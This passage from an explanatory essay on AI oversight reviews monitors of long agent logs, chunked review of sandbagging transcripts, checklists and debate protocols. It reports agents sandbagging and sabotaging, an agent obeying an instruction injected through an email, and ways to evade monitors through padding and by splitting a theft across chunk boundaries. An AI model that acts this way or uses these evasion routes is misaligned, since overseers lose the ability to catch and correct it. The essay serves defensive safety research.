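| At most three signs of harm in a long harmless text | 57.2% | 61.3% | 70.1% |
| An early sign whose consequence comes at least four turns later | 54.1% | 51.8% | 71.2% |
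| Parts that are harmless alone and harmful together | 51.5% | 49.6% | 69.5% |

MAGE did worst on records where the meaning of one part depends on another. A monitor that takes notes as it reads has to choose what to write down before it reaches later parts that may show what matters, while TRACE's compressor reads the whole record before choosing. TRACE still missed nearly four in ten unsafe records in each group.

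The 16 tokens carry information about the particular record. When Hong and colleagues swapped them for tokens from another record of similar length and with the same label, accuracy on a third test fell from 92.1% to 82.5%. But nobody can read the tokens, so a person who doubts a verdict can't check what information the compressor kept. TRACE also used about twice as much memory as direct training (31.9 gigabytes versus 15.4) and took about 18% longer per record. The tests used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and records of at most 32,000 tokens, far shorter than the longest agent logs.

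Keeping the whole record lets the reader see every step, which limits but doesn't prevent the harm an agent can do by fooling the compressor. In one of TRACE's failures, a user asked an agent to read an email that contained an instruction to send the user's flight details to someone else, and the agent obeyed. The record was short and clearly showed the evidence, but TRACE treated the instruction as part of the task.

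### Splitting the record

A developer can also keep every step and have the monitor read a few at a time. Han and colleagues' monitors did best with short review windows.

A comparison on 553 agent transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that splitting transcripts into chunks can help a great deal. The transcripts ran to as many as 150,000 tokens. In 260 of them the agent was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability), in most cases because its instructions told it to. GPT-4.1 mini rated each transcript for deception from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, where the highest chunk score became the transcript's score. The threshold for a flag was 50.

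Of the cases that the whole-record monitor missed, reading in chunks caught about 93% of those in which the agent solved only part of a problem, 86% of those in which it imitated a weaker model and 45% of those in which it refused to work. Chunking helped only slightly with sabotage. Neither method caught any of the 53 transcripts in which the agent reasoned about unnecessary aspects of its task, or any of the 17 in which it gave up too early. The whole-record monitor did better on just one transcript.

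GPT-4.1 mini can reportedly find a planted fact anywhere in a million tokens, but that ability did not protect its judgment in much shorter records. It is less clear why its judgment failed. If the monitor only gave milder scores to whole records, a lower threshold would have caught some of the missed cases without any need to split the records.

More surprisingly, the chunked monitor raised no false alarms on the 293 honest transcripts, although taking the highest of many scores normally produces more false alarms. The result is consistent with an actual rate of up to about 1%.

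Splitting has its own characteristic failure, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate from the others. In their account, several workers read one chunk each and a manager merges their findings. The share of the ideal score that the system keeps is

share kept = task × merging × reading,

where the task factor falls when evidence in different chunks has to be considered together, the merging factor falls when the manager combines good findings badly, and the reading factor falls when workers make mistakes. Factors of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 would leave 77% of the ideal score. Splitting would then be worthwhile if one model reading everything kept less than that.

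Good instructions can prevent some of the loss. Suppose the workers have to find the second-smallest number in a list, and the chunks are 3, 8, 9 and 5, 6, 7. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in its own chunk, the manager sees 8 and 6 and can't recover the answer, 5. If each reports its two smallest numbers, the manager sees 3, 8, 5 and 6 and can find it. Workers in an oversight protocol should likewise report anything that could matter in combination with another chunk, even if it looks harmless alone.

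Splitting texts of 128,000 tokens into chunks helped models answer questions, write summaries and find numbers. It did not help them identify a character whose name was hidden in a long script, because the clues were spread throughout the dialogue. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens made little difference. The best chunk size varied with the model and the task, but Xu and colleagues could usually find a nearly optimal one by trying each size on five documents. Their models date from 2024, and stronger ones may lose less by reading a long text whole.

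An agent that knew where the chunks ended could exploit this weakness. The payment-page agent might copy the passwords into an image file and upload a folder of images thirty messages later. The messages in between could be padding that works even against a monitor immune to dilution and distraction, because it puts the two steps in different chunks and neither chunk contains the whole theft. Running a second monitor on the whole record would give some protection, but it would mean reading everything twice and dealing with false alarms from both monitors.

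### Telling the overseer what to look for

The monitors in *The Oversight Gap* caught visible data leaks much more easily when told what to check, and a study of coding agents found a similar benefit in longer contexts. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), a coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini audited a program and had to produce a result that met 24 requirements. It passed in all ten runs when a detailed checklist was applied from outside, but in only five when it had just a general instruction to check its own work. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the methods were equally good.

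The study also varied the length and relevance of the text around the task. The agent passed eight of ten runs with about 11,000 characters of context and three of ten with about 299,000. It made no difference whether the extra text was relevant to the audit. Even in the long contexts the agent met more than 92% of the requirements, so most failures came from a few omissions. A list that goes through the requirements one by one is well suited to catching the one or two that the agent misses.

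With only ten runs per condition, the drop from eight passes to three is not statistically significant. The agent passed every run of another task, however long the context. The agent was also doing an audit rather than judging someone else's conduct, so the result applies to monitors only by analogy.

Written guidance often doesn't help. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 guides to particular programming jobs and classed 92 as having no detectable effect, four as helpful and two as harmful. One guide that made no clear difference overall lowered one agent's score by 23 points. That agent met three requirements at least 75% of the time without the guide, but only 0% to 12.5% of the time with it. The audit checklist may have worked better because it asked whether specific things were true of the finished result, while the guides explained how to do a job.

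The same distinction might explain why Wood's list of fraud warning signs made auditors more sensitive to irrelevant facts. A checklist for monitors should probably consist of factual questions, such as whether any call sent customer data to an address outside the company, though each added question creates another chance of a false alarm.

### Limiting what may be said

A debate protocol can prevent padding by restricting what the debaters write. Courts have long placed similar limits on evidence. The United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) define evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, that is, if its likelihood ratio is not 1. Courts may not admit irrelevant evidence, and Rule 403 also lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger that it will confuse the issues, mislead the jury, waste time or needlessly repeat other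 evidence substantially outweighs its value.

The word "substantially" favours admitting evidence, and the committee that drafted the rules had reasons for this. In notes printed in the United States Code, it rejected any stricter test of relevance because one item rarely proves anything by itself, remarking that "a brick is not a wall". It also defended background material, such as charts and photographs, which helps people understand a case although nobody disputes it. A rule that admitted only evidence on disputed points would exclude some of this material or lead to endless arguments about it.

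Relevance can also depend on other facts. The committee's example is a spoken warning, which proves that someone knew of a danger only if that person heard it. Likewise, a message approving a backup helps clear the payment-page agent only if it came from someone entitled to approve one. Someone who decides whether such a message is relevant without seeing the rest of the log may exclude important evidence.

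An AI debate could let each side object to irrelevant remarks, but to get the full benefit, objections would have to be ruled on before the debate's judge read the remarks, just as a trial judge can rule on evidence before jurors hear it. A debate judge who also ruled on objections would read the irrelevant remarks anyway, and instructions to disregard irrelevant information have a mixed record. A separate model could make the rulings and pass on only what it allowed. It would have the weaknesses of any filter, and a dishonest debater might object to its opponent's best points in the hope that the model would sometimes wrongly remove one. Checking quotations, as Khan and colleagues did, would not stop irrelevant ones.

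Word limits are simpler, and they let each side, which knows its own case best, decide what to cut. But equal limits do not burden both sides equally. The claim "This program never loses data" takes five words, while refuting it might mean following a value through three functions and explaining what happens if the power fails between two of them. If the refutation takes 300 words and the limit is 150, the false claim wins because the refutation does not fit. The judge could grant extra words for a named point, or the debate could narrow to the step the debaters disagree about, so that the judge never has to read the rest. Narrowing works only if someone can identify the right step, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

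Length penalties similarly disadvantage answers that are long because they are complete. Penalising a long action log seems riskier still. An agent could shorten its log by skipping tests or by packing twenty commands into one script, leaving the overseer with fewer steps and less idea of what each one did. Length penalties make more sense for an agent's final report than for its action log, which should be as long as the actions require.

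### Allowing for judges who make mistakes

All of these measures try to make the overseer's task easier. In 2025 Irving instead proposed changing debate so that some wrong judgments would not change the outcome. Theories of debate usually treat the human judge as a source of answers the protocol can consult. Asking the judge repeatedly and taking the majority answer can remove random errors, but not systematic ones.

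Irving's version assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a rule *R* that marks some questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. His rule must satisfy

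P(*R* marks *x*) ≤ ε,

where *x* is a question drawn at random from some agreed distribution. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's case rests on one human judgment, Bob can overrule it and win. If it rests on a majority of 21 judgments, all of which favour her, Bob can overrule ten and she still has eleven. The protocol therefore rewards arguments that rest on several independent judgments. Such an argument would still succeed if padding occasionally made people misjudge a question.

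Bob can't write out his rule for every possible question, so Irving suggests storing a copy of Bob as he was at the start of the debate. The copy says whether it would mark a given question, and the developer resets it after each answer to keep it consistent. Asking the copy about a random sample of questions shows whether it marks more than it is allowed to. Bob would have to work out a great deal before the debate begins, and Irving doesn't solve this problem.

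Choosing the distribution of questions on which to measure the judge's error rate, ε, is harder. People might misjudge 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet but half of those that skilled debaters put to them. If debaters learned to surround every question with filler that confuses the judge, an error rate measured on plain questions would be useless, and the developer would have to measure it on trained debaters' questions with the filler included. Where nobody knows the true answers, a larger team with more time could recheck a sample, and how often its answers differ from the ordinary judge's would give a rough estimate of ε.

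The allowance may also be too generous to Bob. All the questions about one computer program are a tiny fraction of the questions people could face. If Bob can choose his rule after learning the debate's topic, he might mark every question relevant to it and leave Alice with no human judgment to rely on. Nobody seems to have tried this theoretical proposal with real judges.

### Testing at several lengths

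Testing a remedy only on short records won't show whether it works on long ones. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write tests that expose bugs, illustrates one way to vary length. It keeps the type of bug constant and divides 400 cases equally among four ranges of context length. Success fell from 80% in the shortest range to 52% in the longest for Codex with GPT-5.4, and from 44% to 20% for a weaker agent. Longer cases also require agents to reconstruct more intermediate steps, so part of the drop reflects harder problems.

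To isolate the effect of padding, a tester has to keep the case the same and change only the text around it, as the code-auditing study did. For a monitor, the tester would take records with one harmful step, pair each with a clean version as Han and colleagues did, and add the same filler to both. The filler should appear in different places and include plausible and flattering material as well as routine commands. Some harmful acts should be split between distant steps, since a monitor that reads in chunks could pass every other test and fail on those.

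Testers should report both the catch rate and the false rejection rate at every record length, to distinguish a monitor that is better at detecting harm from one that just flags more records. They should also publish the monitor's scores, not just its flags. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in false rejections from 5% to 10% requires about 430 clean records at each length, or fewer if the same records are used at every length. Filler written by the tester may be easier to ignore than filler an agent has learned to write, so some filler should come from a model rewarded for getting harmful records past the monitor.
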